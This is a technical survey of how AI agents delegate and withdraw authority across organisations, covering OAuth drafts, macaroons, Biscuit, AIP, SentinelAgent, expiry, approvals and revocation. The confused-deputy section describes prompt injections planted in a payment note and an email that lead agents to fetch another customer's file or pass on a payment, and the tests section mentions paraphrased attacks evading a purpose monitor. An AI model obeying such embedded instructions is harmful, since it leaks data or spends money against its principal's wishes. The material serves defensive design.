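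The new token can name both the party the work is done for and the party doing it, which is recorded in an entry called "act", for actor. If the actor got its authority from an earlier actor, the server can place a second "act" entry inside the first. A token for Cedar's agent would name Alder as the subject and Cedar's agent as the current actor, with Birch's agent nested inside that entry.

The nested entries are only a history of earlier actors. Under the standard, a service that decides on access must consider the token's top-level contents and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. This rule makes sense because a nested entry names an agent without recording what it was allowed to do, so it gives the service no limit to enforce. If the token for Cedar permits reading and writing, the nested entry doesn't show that Birch could only read. Alder's file server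 has to rely on the authorization server to have compared Birch's and Cedar's permissions before it issued the token.

The server is also the only party that writes the history. Birch's agent signs no entry, so Birch could later deny that the agent had delegated anything. A server that combined tokens from two unrelated jobs by mistake would record a chain of delegation that never happened. Prasad and colleagues note that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a path across several exchanges.

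Several individual drafts propose such rules, including the one by Prasad and colleagues. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would give actor entries the same structure across several kinds of token. The companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), adds signed receipts for earlier steps. Both McGuinness drafts were due to expire around the end of October 2026 unless renewed.

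Transaction tokens carry the identity of the original principal from service to service, but only within one organisation. An OAuth draft adds fields for agents. Birch could use the tokens to keep Alder's name attached to a request as it passes between Birch's own systems. According to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the tokens don't cover organisations that lack a common authorization server, and they have no rules for narrowing permissions as a request is passed along.

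#### Crossing from one company's server to another's

Identity chaining extends token exchange across company boundaries. Birch's agent requests a grant from Birch's authorization server, addressed to Cedar's authorization server. The grant is a signed statement of who is calling and for whom. The agent presents it to Cedar's server, which checks the signature and issues its own access token for Cedar's cleaning service. Each company's services still accept access tokens only from that company's server.

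Cedar's server must already trust the key of Birch's server, and it verifies only Birch's account of Alder's wishes. That is enough if Birch will pay the bill whatever happens, but it is weak evidence that Alder agreed to anything, since Cedar sees nothing that Alder has signed.

The proposal is fairly mature. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026) had reached version 12 as a working-group draft by May 2026. Its last call for comments had ended, and it was waiting for the responsible IETF director to let it proceed, although one operations reviewer had marked it "Not Ready". The working group's write-up lists implementations or building blocks from Keycloak, Okta, Auth0, Ping Identity and WSO2.

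The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, also a working-group draft, applies the same pattern where two applications already rely on the same company login provider. An employee logs in once, and an agent then exchanges proof of that login with the provider for a grant that the second application's authorization server will accept. The employee doesn't have to approve the connection in a separate window, and the provider can apply the employer's rules on which applications may connect. This would suit Alder's staff using an outside application that accepts Alder's login system, but it doesn't help Alder and Cedar, because they have no login provider in common.

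#### The proposed delegation_chain claim

Liu and colleagues propose adding the missing limits to the token. They keep "act" to identify the current actor and add a list, delegation_chain, with one record for each step. Each record must contain the identifiers of the delegating and receiving agents, the time, and the authorization server's signature. It may also contain the permissions, a detailed policy, a readable summary and a reference to the original human consent. The draft recommends that the delegating agent also sign the record, so that a dishonest server can't invent a delegation and the agent can't deny one it made.

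When Birch's agent requests a token for Cedar's, the server checks that Birch's token is valid and allows delegation, that the requested permissions are a subset of Birch's, and that Cedar's agent is genuine and active. The server may also pause to request a person's approval. The draft recommends pausing the first time a user's authority goes to a new agent, for risky operations such as payments, and when a step crosses into another organisation without an existing agreement. Cedar's involvement would meet at least two of these conditions, so somebody at Alder would probably get a request to approve Cedar's access to the payment table.

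The weakness is that much of the record is optional. In the minimal form, a record omits the permissions, the policy and the delegating agent's signature, and only the finished token shows what the holder may do. A service that receives such a token can see that Alder's authority passed through Birch, but not what Birch was allowed to pass on, which is the gap the draft was meant to close. The records also don't contain a hash of their parent. They are linked by matching names and times and, where the server includes it, the reference to the original consent. The server's signature on the whole token prevents outsiders from rearranging the records, but the server itself can still do so.

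Cedar would need to trust every authorization server in the chain, both Alder's and Birch's. The draft dates from June 2026, is an individual submission and expires on 8 December. It covers only chains in a single line and defers the case where an agent receives authority from two others.

### When the holder narrows the token

In the other family, the later steps don't involve the server. Birch's agent adds restrictions to the token it received from Alder and passes it to Cedar, all without a network call.

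Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret with a text to produce a code. Alder's server has a secret key K. For a token with the identifier m, it computes s₀ = H(K, m) and gives Birch the token with the code s₀. To restrict the token, Birch adds a condition c₁, such as "payment table only", and computes s₁ = H(s₀, c₁). It passes m, c₁ and s₁ to Cedar, but not s₀. Cedar can add a condition c₂ in the same way, but it can't remove c₁, because that would require s₀, which nobody can compute from s₁. Alder's server can use K to repeat the whole calculation and check that the final code matches the one it receives.

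This takes little computation and works well when the company that issued the token also checks it. But Cedar can't check the token, because it doesn't have K. If Alder gave it K, Cedar could make its own tokens. Prakash lists this as one of three limitations that prevent wider use. Prakash also says macaroon conditions are too simple for time limits and budgets. That seems too harsh, because a condition can be any test the server can run.

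Biscuit tokens replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block, which sets out the original authority and contains a new public key. The holder receives the matching private key. To narrow the token's authority, the holder adds a block containing another new public key and signs it with the private key it received. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain of signatures. The blocks express their limits in Datalog, a small logic language, and a request must satisfy the checks in every block. If Birch added a block offering write access, the limit in Alder's first block would still apply.

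Biscuit is only a token format. Prakash points out that it has no method for finding out who owns which key and no agreed place in an A2A or MCP message, so two companies that both use it may still be unable to work together.

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine the two families. An authorization server issues the first token and ties it to a client's key. That client can then sign a narrower token tied to another client's key, and so on. Alder's authorization server would issue a token to Birch's agent, which would sign a second one for Cedar's agent. Cedar's agent would present both tokens to Alder's file server, with a fresh signature to prove that it holds the key tied to the second. The file server would need to trust only Alder's authorization server, because Birch's right to sign comes from the first token.

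Li and colleagues require the file server to reject a chain unless it can establish that each token is no broader than the one before. They don't specify how Birch finds Cedar's public key or how to compare permissions that a company has defined for itself. Their individual draft dates from July 2026 and expires on 25 January 2027.

Prakash proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which builds on Biscuit. The first block of the token lists the original authority, its permissions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the number of further delegations allowed (three by default). Each agent that delegates appends a signed block with the recipient, the narrower permissions and a reason. The token can travel in the metadata of an A2A task. AIP also gives each agent a published, signed identity file, so a relying party can find the keys for the names in the token.

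| Mechanism | Who creates a new link | What Cedar can check for itself | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange with nested "act" | An authorization server | The server's signature, the final permissions and the current actor | Adopted standard |
| Identity chaining | The sending company's server; the receiver's then issues its own token | The sending server's signature on its account | Working-group draft |
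| delegation_chain | An authorization server, preferably with the delegating agent | Each server's signature, and each step's limits where the record includes them | Individual draft |
| Macaroons | The holder | Nothing without the issuer's secret | Published design |
| Biscuit | The holder | Every signature and limit | Open token format |
| OAuth Delegated Authorization | The holder, after the server's first token | Every signature, key and limit | Individual draft |
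| AIP | The holder | Every signature and limit, and the agents' names | Preprint with open code |

The public-key designs that let the holder narrow the delegated authority come closest to what Cedar needs. Companies that already run OAuth servers may still start with token exchange or identity chaining, because existing products support them and the other designs have been used little or not at all between companies.

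### Tests of AIP and SentinelAgent

Prakash wrote AIP in Python and in Rust and measured both versions on an Apple laptop. A token with one delegation block, which is all the chain from Alder through Birch to Cedar requires, took 832 bytes in Python and 940 in Rust. Checking it took 0.18 and 0.29 milliseconds. Each further block added roughly 340 to 380 bytes. At five delegations, the token was still under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to check.

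In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one agent delegated a task to another ten times. AIP took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%, and the language model took nearly all the rest. AIP is therefore fast enough to check a chain on every request. However, the web-request tests ran on a single machine, so they exclude normal network delays, and Prakash has not tried AIP with real users or across data centres.

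The security results are less informative than they look. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, while ordinary signed tokens rejected 67%. The 600 attempts were six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times, and software that applies a fixed rule will usually give the same answer each time. The two kinds that the ordinary tokens missed were exceeding the permitted number of delegations and leaving the reason blank. AIP has rules against both and the ordinary tokens didn't, so the comparison shows which rules each system had. A dishonest agent could also give a false reason, because AIP checks only that the field isn't empty.

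AIP's signatures prevent Birch from removing Alder's limits. The relying party's software must then compare each request with those limits. Prakash calls the protection against widening a "cryptographic guarantee", but concedes that AIP can't protect against a relying party that skips the checks. AIP also doesn't meet Reece's requirement for proof of possession, so someone who steals a token can use it until it expires unless the connection itself provides protection. This is one reason Prakash prefers token lifetimes under an hour.

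SentinelAgent instead sends every delegation through one central service. An agent that wants to delegate asks the service for a token, and the service refuses if the requested permissions exceed the agent's own. The service also compares the stated purpose with the original request, blocks calls that aren't on a list derived from the permissions, and checks the type of any output. Patil reports that issuing a token took 8.9 milliseconds and that the checks for a whole step took about 20 milliseconds, mostly because of the language model that judges the purpose.

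Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks. It blocked all the attacks and none of the 366 legitimate requests. The list of permitted calls alone stopped 130 attacks, and the output check caught the other 20. The judgement of purpose caught only 13% of attacks paraphrased to sound harmless. After training on 190 examples it caught 88.3% in cross-validation, but Patil has not shown that this holds against careful paraphrasing.

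Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges building the attack categories so that one of the checks could catch them. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop attacks designed by others. An automated search through 2.7 million states of a formal model found no violation of the narrowing rule, which supports the design but doesn't rule out a mistake in the roughly 350 lines of code that implement it.

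For companies that don't trust each other, the larger problem is how the tokens are signed. The central service signs them with a shared-secret code, as macaroons do, so Cedar would have to ask the service whether a token is genuine. Alder, Birch and Cedar would first have to agree on who runs it. Patil intends the system for federal agencies, which could conceivably share an operator. An attacker who took over the service could grant anything to anyone, and Patil suggests requiring signatures from two of three copies of the service to reduce that risk.

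### Agents that pass on whatever they receive

A delegation chain can be valid at every step while the task drifts away from what the principal wanted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as both splitting up a task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition also requires clear roles and some basis for trust between the parties.

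They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate will carry out without thinking about them. They argue that for current AI agents, this zone includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. A small misunderstanding can then pass from Alder to Birch to Cedar, with each agent forwarding it. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and to check with the delegator or a person.

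They also suggest matching the amount of control to the task, above all to how easily somebody can check the result and undo the effects. Cleaning a copy of the payment table is a good candidate for delegation, since Birch can compare a sample with the original and throw the copy away. Sending a message to one of Alder's suppliers is a poor candidate because nobody can take it back, so a delegation record could permit the cleaning and leave out the messaging.

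The paper's technical proposal is "Delegation Capability Tokens", which Prakash describes as based on macaroons. Prakash calls the proposal a position paper without a protocol or an implementation, so it has no figures to compare with AIP's. If the tokens used plain macaroons, Cedar could not verify them without Alder's secret.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also do harm by using valid authority on the wrong person's property. It then becomes a confused deputy, meaning that someone has induced it to use authority they don't have themselves.

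Suppose Birch stores every customer's supplier files on one server, and its agent is allowed to read them all. One of Alder's suppliers has put a sentence in a payment note telling the reader to compare the figures with those in another customer's file, which it names. The agent treats the sentence as an instruction and requests the file. The server checks that the request comes from Birch's agent and that the agent is allowed to read supplier files, then returns a competitor's data, which may end up in Alder's report.

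Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case that ends in a payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had only allowed it to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The bank or other service at the end can identify the caller but cannot tell that the request came from an email.

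They see three differences from the older form of the problem in ordinary software. A language model's decisions depend on the text it is given and are not fully predictable. Authority is spread over several people, agents and services. An attacker can act through a document that the agent will read, without calling the program directly.

For each request, Birch's server should therefore check that the agent has authority for this action in this task, and that the principal of the task has a right to this particular file. Reece's list also requires both checks.

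| File requested during Alder's task | Agent's authority | Alder's right to the file | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's supplier payments | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Alder's payroll | No, the grant covers supplier records only | Yes | Refuse |
| Another customer's supplier payments | Yes, through the agent's general access | No | Refuse |

With only the first check, the agent could read the competitor's file, and with only the second, it could read Alder's payroll, which has nothing to do with the report. The server must also take the principal's name from the verified delegation chain. If it accepted a name the agent typed into the request, the hidden sentence that named the file could also name the other customer as principal.

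A stricter remedy is to give the agent no general access. In an object-capability system, a program can use only the resources it has been given references to, and the reference itself grants the permission. Birch's agent would start Alder's task with references only to Alder's files, so it couldn't open the competitor's file even if the hidden sentence named it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this restriction all the way from the person to the final tool.

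Neither remedy protects Alder from misuse of its own data. Birch's agent is allowed to read the payment table and send messages to Cedar, so a hidden instruction could make it send Cedar the whole table when Cedar needed only two columns. To catch that, a server has to check what the agent has already read before letting it write anywhere. Agents can also combine harmless facts into sensitive ones, for instance by working out from payment dates and delivery records that a supplier is about to lose its largest customer. Surapani and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved, because limits on single requests don't restrict what an agent can infer from all its requests together.

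## Setting expiry times and renewing authority during a long task

Birch's permission to read Alder's supplier records lasts until 15:00, but the access token that its agent shows to Alder's file server might last only 15 minutes. A developer who confuses the two could issue tokens that last six hours, or write an agent that abandons the report at 09:15. The job has four separate lifetimes:

| Lifetime | What it limits | In the example | What follows when it ends |
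|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | How long the agent can prove who it is with one key | As long as Birch's agent keeps the key | Birch must vouch for a new key |
| Delegation | How long the agent may act for Alder | Birch until 15:00, Cedar until 14:00 | The agent needs a new grant |
| Access token | How long a service accepts one token | 15 minutes | The agent gets another token |
| Task deadline | When the result is due | Report at 15:00, clean data at 14:00 | The result is late |

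Birch's delegation expires at 15:00, which is also when its report is due. At 15:10, the file server would refuse a request from Birch's agent for another file, but A2A wouldn't stop the agent from delivering the report, because the protocol has no deadline field. Alder can then decide whether it still wants the report.

An agent can lose its delegated authority if its identity key changes during a task. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from July, recommends that agents generate a new key pair for each session. But Alder's delegation record contains the public key of Birch's agent. If the agent restarts at noon with a new key, it can't use the record, and Alder has to sign another one.

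### The parent-expiry rule and disagreeing clocks

Attenuation also applies to time, so a delegated credential must not expire after its parent, the credential it came from. If Alder's grant ends at E₁ and Birch's grant to Cedar ends at E₂, then E₂ ≤ E₁. Sweeney applies this rule by including the end time in the permission that the server compares with the parent's.

The same limit applies to access tokens. A server that issues a token at time t, with a normal lifetime L, should use the earliest end time available:

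expiry = min(t + L, E₁, E₂, …)

A 15-minute token that Cedar's agent obtains at 13:50 therefore ends at 14:00, not 14:05.

Clocks at different companies rarely agree exactly. Suppose Birch's clock is 40 seconds fast and Birch signs a grant for Cedar that starts immediately. When the grant arrives, Cedar's clock still shows a time before the start, so Cedar rejects a valid grant. If each company keeps its clocks within 30 seconds of the true time, any two can differ by at most 60 seconds. Cedar can then accept credentials up to 60 seconds before they start and 60 seconds after they end.

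Cedar should use this allowance only when it compares a credential with its own clock. Checking that E₂ ≤ E₁ needs no allowance because it compares two written times, and adding one would let every step in a chain extend the expiry by another minute. The allowance also lets access continue after the written expiry. A file server whose clock is 30 seconds slow would accept a credential that expires at 15:00 until 15:01:30. If Alder needs access to stop by 15:00, it should write 14:58 in the grant.

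### Twenty-three renewals

Birch's agent needs 24 tokens of 15 minutes to cover six hours, so it renews 23 times after getting the first. If each renewal independently fails 0.5% of the time, all of them succeed with probability 0.995²³ ≈ 0.89, so at least one fails in about 11% of tasks. If Cedar's agent spends two hours cleaning the data, it adds 7 renewals, and the chance of at least one failure across the whole report rises to about 14%.

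The 0.5% is an assumption, and real failures tend to cluster. While Alder's authorization server is down, every attempt fails, so retrying a second later doesn't help much. Renewing early helps more. If the agent asks for a new token when the old one is ten minutes old, it has five minutes to keep trying before it loses access. It then renews 35 times instead of 23, but an outage shorter than five minutes doesn't interrupt the work.

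Longer outages will still leave an agent without a valid token. An expired token should only pause a task. A few minutes' delay is tolerable, but the agent shouldn't lose five hours of analysis. A2A allows for this. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for the task data, classes a task that lacks authorisation as interrupted rather than ended. If Birch's agent instead reports a failure because its token ran out at 14:30, Alder has to open a new task, and the two firms may argue over who pays for the repeated work.

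The calling program also has to distinguish a task paused for authorisation from one that has ended. The agent framework AG2 reports such a pause as an error, alongside those for failed, rejected and cancelled tasks. According to its documentation, developers should supply the credential and retry. A program that treats all these errors as final would abandon a task it could have resumed.

An agent whose token has expired, or is about to, has four choices:

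| Choice | When it fits | What Birch's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The delegation is valid and the server answers | Gets a new token and carries on |
| Pause | The server is down, or a person has to decide | Saves its progress and keeps the task open |
| Finish a safe minimum | Some work needs no further access | Analyses the files it already has, but opens no others and spends nothing |
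| Fail | The delegation has ended and Alder won't extend it, or Alder has refused | Returns any partial results and gives the reason |

The agent should distinguish between a server that doesn't answer and one that refuses. A refusal may mean that Alder has withdrawn the grant, and Alder may then no longer want the agent to do even the "safe minimum". Alder and Birch should therefore agree in advance on what that minimum includes.

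A single request can also outlast the permission it started with. Microsoft's *Cross-org policy federation above identity* (2026), a proposed design for its agent governance toolkit, lets a service check its policy once, at the start of a call, and honour the result until the call ends. If the policy expires during a long call, the service may refuse to continue and return the error "policy_expired". The agent then proves its identity again, fetches the current policy and retries if it is still allowed to. For a large file transfer, the agent must be able to resume where it stopped, because it may never finish if it has to start again each time.

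Pausing a task doesn't extend the delegation. If Cedar's agent pauses at 13:30 and the person who can help returns at 14:15, Cedar's delegation will already have ended. Birch would have to sign a new one, which could last until 15:00 at the latest.

### Asking for authority in the middle of a task

A2A calls the paused state TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED. It is useful both when a token has expired and when an agent discovers that it needs authority its principal never granted.

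Suppose Cedar's agent finds that the payment table identifies suppliers only by code, so it also needs the supplier address table, which its grant doesn't cover. It moves its task to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and explains why in the status message. Birch's agent, which gave it the task, can supply the authority, negotiate, refuse or pass the request up, as Ghumare explains. Alder has let Birch read all its supplier records, so Birch can sign a new grant that includes the address table.

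Suppose Cedar's agent wants Alder's bank statements to confirm that the payments went through. Birch has no authority over those statements. Section 7.6.2 of the A2A specification allows Birch's agent to move its own task into the same state, so that Alder sees the report task pause and someone there can decide. AGNTCY points out that this person knows what job Alder ordered and can judge the request against it. However, the person sees only the explanation that Birch's agent passes on, which may be incomplete or wrong.

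The credential should come back by a different route, because Birch's agent can read it if Alder puts it in an A2A message to Birch. Ghumare says credentials should arrive over a separate channel controlled by the agent that asked for them. An example in the gateway documentation from the software vendor MuleSoft puts an access token inside the message. Doing so is less of a problem when the two parties talk directly than when a third company sits between them. If Alder ties the token to Cedar's key, Birch can't use it even if it sees it.

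TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED shows only that the task is waiting. Section 7.6.4 of the specification's working draft, as AGNTCY quoted it in August 2026, does not define the resulting permission's scope or form, how long it lasts, or how to revoke it. The section forbids agents to treat the change of state as permission for anything, or to assume that a credential they obtain during the pause covers later messages on the same task. Ghumare, who consulted the specification on 17 August, reports the same two restrictions.

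If somebody at Alder answers "yes" to the request for bank statements, it is unclear whether Cedar may read one month or ten years of them, and whether it may read more later. The draft lets the agent's software, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension define what that answer permits. Leaving this to the software is risky when three companies are involved, because each company's software may interpret the answer differently. Alder would do better to reply with a signed credential that states its limits.

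AGNTCY has sketched such a credential but doesn't issue it yet. The credential contains the approver, the chain of agents, the task number, the permitted action and resource, the agent's key and an expiry time. It doesn't limit the agent to the job's purpose, because the purpose is written in ordinary prose and a file server can't test a request against it. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is another attempt to fill the gap. It dates from May, is experimental and may still change in ways that break existing software.

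Frequent pauses also wear people out, and a tired approver may start to agree to everything. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026), an individual draft from August, proposes collecting the permissions for all the steps and asking for them once. This works for steps the agent can predict. Cedar's agent found out only when it opened the data that it needed the address table. If it had asked at the start for everything it might need, it would have held more authority than the job required.

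### A human approval that works once

Some actions need a person's approval even when the agent's authority is valid. Suppose Alder requires a person to approve every export of bank records, and its finance manager approves sending the September statement to Cedar's agent.

Reece's tenth requirement binds the approval to the exact action, including its details, target and principal. This approval covers exporting the September statement on Alder's behalf. If Cedar's agent uses it to request the August statement, the file server must refuse. The approver must also be someone other than the acting agent. If the agent is logged in with the finance manager's own password, no record can prove that the manager approved anything.

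What the manager saw must match what the agent then does. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, have the service itself describe the action. Their individual draft dates from June and expires on 27 December. Applied to the bank statement, it would work like this:

1. Cedar's agent asks Alder's file server for the September statement, using its ordinary token.
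2. The file server replies with a signed challenge that describes the request and contains a transaction number and an expiry time.
3. Cedar's agent sends the challenge to Birch's agent, which forwards it to Alder's software. Neither may change it.
4. Alder's software checks the signature and passes the challenge to an authorization server, which asks the finance manager.
5. If the manager agrees, the server issues a token for that transaction, which travels back to Cedar's agent.
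6. Cedar's agent repeats the request with the new token, and the file server checks that the two match.

The agents may add their own descriptions, but Alder's software must not rely on them when it shows the manager the request. This prevents Birch from presenting a bank export as an address lookup. The signature still doesn't prove that the manager read or understood the text.

In the draft's example, the challenge for a £5,000 payment lasts 300 seconds. This suits somebody with a phone in hand, but a finance manager in a meeting would miss it. Cedar's task could stay paused, and its agent would request a new challenge later.

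Reece requires the file server to use up an approval only when it admits the action, not while it is still checking the request. If Cedar's agent presents the manager's approval just after the agent's ordinary token has expired, the server refuses the request and must release any hold it has placed on the approval. The agent can then renew its token and present the approval again.

If a refused request used up an approval, a dishonest agent could waste approvals by repeatedly asking for something slightly different from what was approved. The finance manager would have to keep approving the same export, and the log would show only correct refusals.

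Once the server has admitted the export, the same approval must not work again, even though its signature is still valid. The log should show two attempts, one admitted and one refused because the approval had already been used. Single use is harder to enforce if Alder runs several copies of the file server, since each could admit the request once. A copy that can't confirm the approval is unused should refuse the request.

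Sometimes the connection drops after the server has admitted the action, and the agent can't tell whether it took effect. Reece forbids a blind retry with the same approval, so the two sides have to find out what happened to the first attempt. A blind retry of a payment could send the money twice, though a second copy of a bank statement would do little harm.

### How short a token's life should be

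The main argument for short lifetimes is that they limit the damage from theft. A thief who copies a 15-minute bearer token can use it for at most 15 minutes, and on average for half that, whereas a six-hour token could work for up to six hours. Alder's server can also apply a changed decision at each renewal by declining to issue the next token.

A thief who copies the agent's private key instead, or takes over the agent, can renew tokens until the delegation ends or Alder withdraws it. Some designs also give the agent a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens, and it is worth stealing too. Sweeney keeps refresh tokens on a central server, where the agent can't reach them.

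The main drawback of short lifetimes is that the agent depends on the issuer throughout the task. With 15-minute tokens, Birch's agent will stop within 15 minutes if Alder's authorization server goes down. The file server can still check each token without calling another server, so only the agent needs the authorization server, to renew its token between requests. Sweeney's design depends much more heavily on its central server, which makes every call on the agent's behalf. If that server goes down, work stops at once, however long the tokens last.

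Shorter token lifetimes also make renewal failures more likely during a long task. At the same 0.5% failure rate, a six-hour task would need 71 renewals with five-minute tokens, and at least one renewal would fail in 30% of such tasks. With one-hour tokens, it would need five renewals, and at least one would fail in 2.5% of tasks.

Current proposals mostly settle between a few minutes and an hour:

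| Proposal | Credential | Lifetime | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | Signed statement with which an agent logs in | 5 minutes at most | Individual draft |
| Sweeney | Token for using delegated authority | 15 minutes recommended, 1 hour at most | Individual draft |
| Microsoft | Agent's identity token | 15 minutes | Proposed vendor design |
| Rosomakho and colleagues | Challenge for one action | 5 minutes in the example | Individual draft |
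| Prakash | AIP token | Under an hour preferred | Preprint |
| King and colleagues | Agent's credentials | Hours or days | Expired individual draft |

None of these is an adopted standard. King and colleagues allow hours or days for an agent's credentials and Sweeney allows 15 minutes for a token, but these figures don't contradict each other because they cover different things. Sweeney justifies the 15 minutes by the damage one stolen token could do, but gives no measurements of thefts or failed renewals.

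Alder can therefore set each token's lifetime according to what the token allows. If Cedar's token only permits reading the payment table, and works only with Cedar's key, an hour is reasonable. A token that allows someone to export bank statements or spend money should last minutes.

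## Withdrawing authority across organisations

Suppose that at 11:00 Birch notices Cedar's agent reading payment records that it doesn't need for the cleaning. Birch signed Cedar's grant, so Birch can withdraw it three hours before it would have expired. But the records are on Alder's file server, which will keep answering Cedar's requests until it receives notice of the withdrawal. Birch has to choose what to revoke, tell Alder, and find out whether Alder's servers have applied the revocation.

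### Choosing what to revoke

| Item | Who can revoke it | When that fits | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | The server that issued it | A copy of the token has leaked | Requests that use that token |
| One delegation | The company that signed it | The job is over, or the partner should no longer do it | That grant, and any authority that depends on it |
| Key | The company that owns it | Somebody else may have the private key | Everything tied to the key, for every customer |
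| Agent | The company that runs it | The agent has misbehaved, or someone has taken it over | All the agent's work, for every customer |

Birch needs the single delegation revoked. If it had only Cedar's token revoked, Cedar's agent would still hold a valid grant and could get another token within seconds. Revoking Cedar's key would go too far, because Cedar's agent also works for other customers. Only Cedar can revoke the key for everyone, though Alder can refuse it on its own servers without asking anybody.

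If a thief has copied the private key of Birch's agent, the broader measure is needed, because withdrawing one grant at a time leaves the thief free to use the others. The theft also casts doubt on records dated before it, since the thief can sign a grant at noon and date it 09:30. Alder and Cedar should accept only the records they held before the theft, and ask Birch to sign the rest again with a new key.

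### How the news travels

Alder's file server could check Cedar's grant with Birch on every call. OAuth has a standard query for this, called token introspection. The answer is always current, but every call then depends on Birch, with the delays and loss of privacy that Reece objects to. When Birch doesn't answer, Alder has to choose between refusing legitimate requests and admitting requests whose grant Birch may have revoked.

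A signed status list is a single file in which Birch publishes the status of all its grants. Each grant has a numbered position in the file, which holds 0 if the grant is valid and 1 if it has been revoked. Alder's server downloads the file every few minutes, verifies the signature and looks up Cedar's position in its own copy. Because the file covers every grant, Birch can't tell from a download which one Alder is checking. The W3C adopted a format for such lists, Bitstring Status List, as a standard in May 2025.

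Birch could also report a revocation as soon as it happens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework describes how one company passes signed security events to another, and its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, such as "session revoked". The sender can push each event to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for waiting events. Pushing is quick, but the receiver can't distinguish a lost message from a period with no revocations.

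Global Token Revocation, an individual Internet-Draft, lets one company ask another's authorization server to cancel all of a user's tokens and require a new login. This suits a hijacked account better than a single job that has gone wrong. Version 06 dates from February 2026, so it would have lapsed in August unless somebody renewed it. A 2013 OAuth standard lets a program cancel one token at the server that issued it, but warns that the cancellation may take time to reach other servers.

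Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, simulated ten such designs with 1,000 gateways, the programs that stand in front of tools and admit or refuse each call. They set limits in advance on delay, lost service and traffic, then blocked the operator's messages to a fifth of the gateways. Two designs stayed within every limit. In the first, the gateways polled a signed log every ten seconds and admitted about 51 revoked calls per gateway. The second combined pushed events with a repair path, which let gateways get missed events from one another or from a log, and admitted fewer than one revoked call per gateway.

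The repair design used eight messages per gateway, polling used six, and asking at every call used 600. When the researchers blocked half the gateways, the repair design needed 9.5 messages, which exceeded the limit of 8.1. The researchers tested simplified models, not the actual products, so the ranking could change in a real network. The results are still a fair argument for pushing events and keeping a list or log as a backup.

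### Checking offline with old information

If Alder's server checks a stored list, it will sometimes use outdated information. A signature prevents someone who wants Cedar to keep its access from forging a new list, but they might still be able to block the download of a real one. The server would then still have Birch's signed list from 10:58, on which Cedar's grant is valid.

The staleness bound limits this problem because each list is dated and the server won't act on one that is too old. The server should also reject any list older than one it has already seen, or an attacker could replace today's list with yesterday's.

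A very short bound on the list's age brings back the dependence on a live server that offline checking was meant to avoid. With a one-minute bound, Cedar's legitimate work would stop whenever Birch's web server was down for more than a minute. Reece suggests requiring fresher lists for actions with more serious consequences. Alder might accept a ten-minute-old list for reading a payment table, but insist on one less than a minute old before releasing money.

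### Computing the exposure

Exposure is the number of calls that can succeed after someone withdraws the authority for them. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives a budget for exposure of v(TTL + δ), where v is the rate of calls, TTL is the longest time a relying party uses stored information, and δ is the time news of the withdrawal takes to become available.

Suppose Cedar's agent makes ten calls a minute. If tokens stop working only when they expire, a 15-minute token issued just before the withdrawal works for another 15 minutes, which allows up to 10 × 15 = 150 calls. If Birch takes one minute to publish its list and Alder's server refreshes its copy every five minutes, the token works for at most six minutes after the withdrawal, which allows up to 60 calls.

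| Arrangement | Longest gap | Calls at ten a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Alder checks only the written expiry of Cedar's grant | 3 hours | 1,800 |
| 15-minute token, expiry alone | 15 minutes | 150 |
| 5-minute token, expiry alone | 5 minutes | 50 |
| List refreshed every 5 minutes, published within 1 minute | 6 minutes | 60 |
| The same list, with updates blocked and a staleness bound of 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 110 |

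These are maximums. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment, the 15-minute token has an average of 7.5 minutes left, enough for 75 calls. The list takes an average of 3.5 minutes, enough for 35 calls.

A five-minute token without any list does slightly better than the list but requires many more renewals. However, the token figures assume that Birch notifies Alder's authorization server, which issues Cedar's tokens, of the withdrawal before the next renewal. If Birch never does, the server will keep renewing the tokens until 14:00, and the exposure returns to 1,800 calls. Short tokens therefore still need one of the channels above, though only between Birch and a single server at Alder.

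Delays add up when notice of a withdrawal passes through an intermediary. Suppose Alder withdraws Birch's grant, and Cedar finds out only from a list that Birch compiles from Alder's. With the same timings at each step, Cedar could keep working for Birch for 12 minutes. Birch might also delay reporting that it has lost the job. Cedar should therefore download Alder's list itself.

These totals leave out operations the server admitted before the withdrawal but hasn't finished. If three of Cedar's requests are in progress at 11:00, the totals become 153 and 63. Some services check authority only at the start of a call, as Microsoft's proposed design allows, so a large export could continue for half an hour after the list has changed. Alder can shorten this delay by sending large files in parts and checking authority again before each part.

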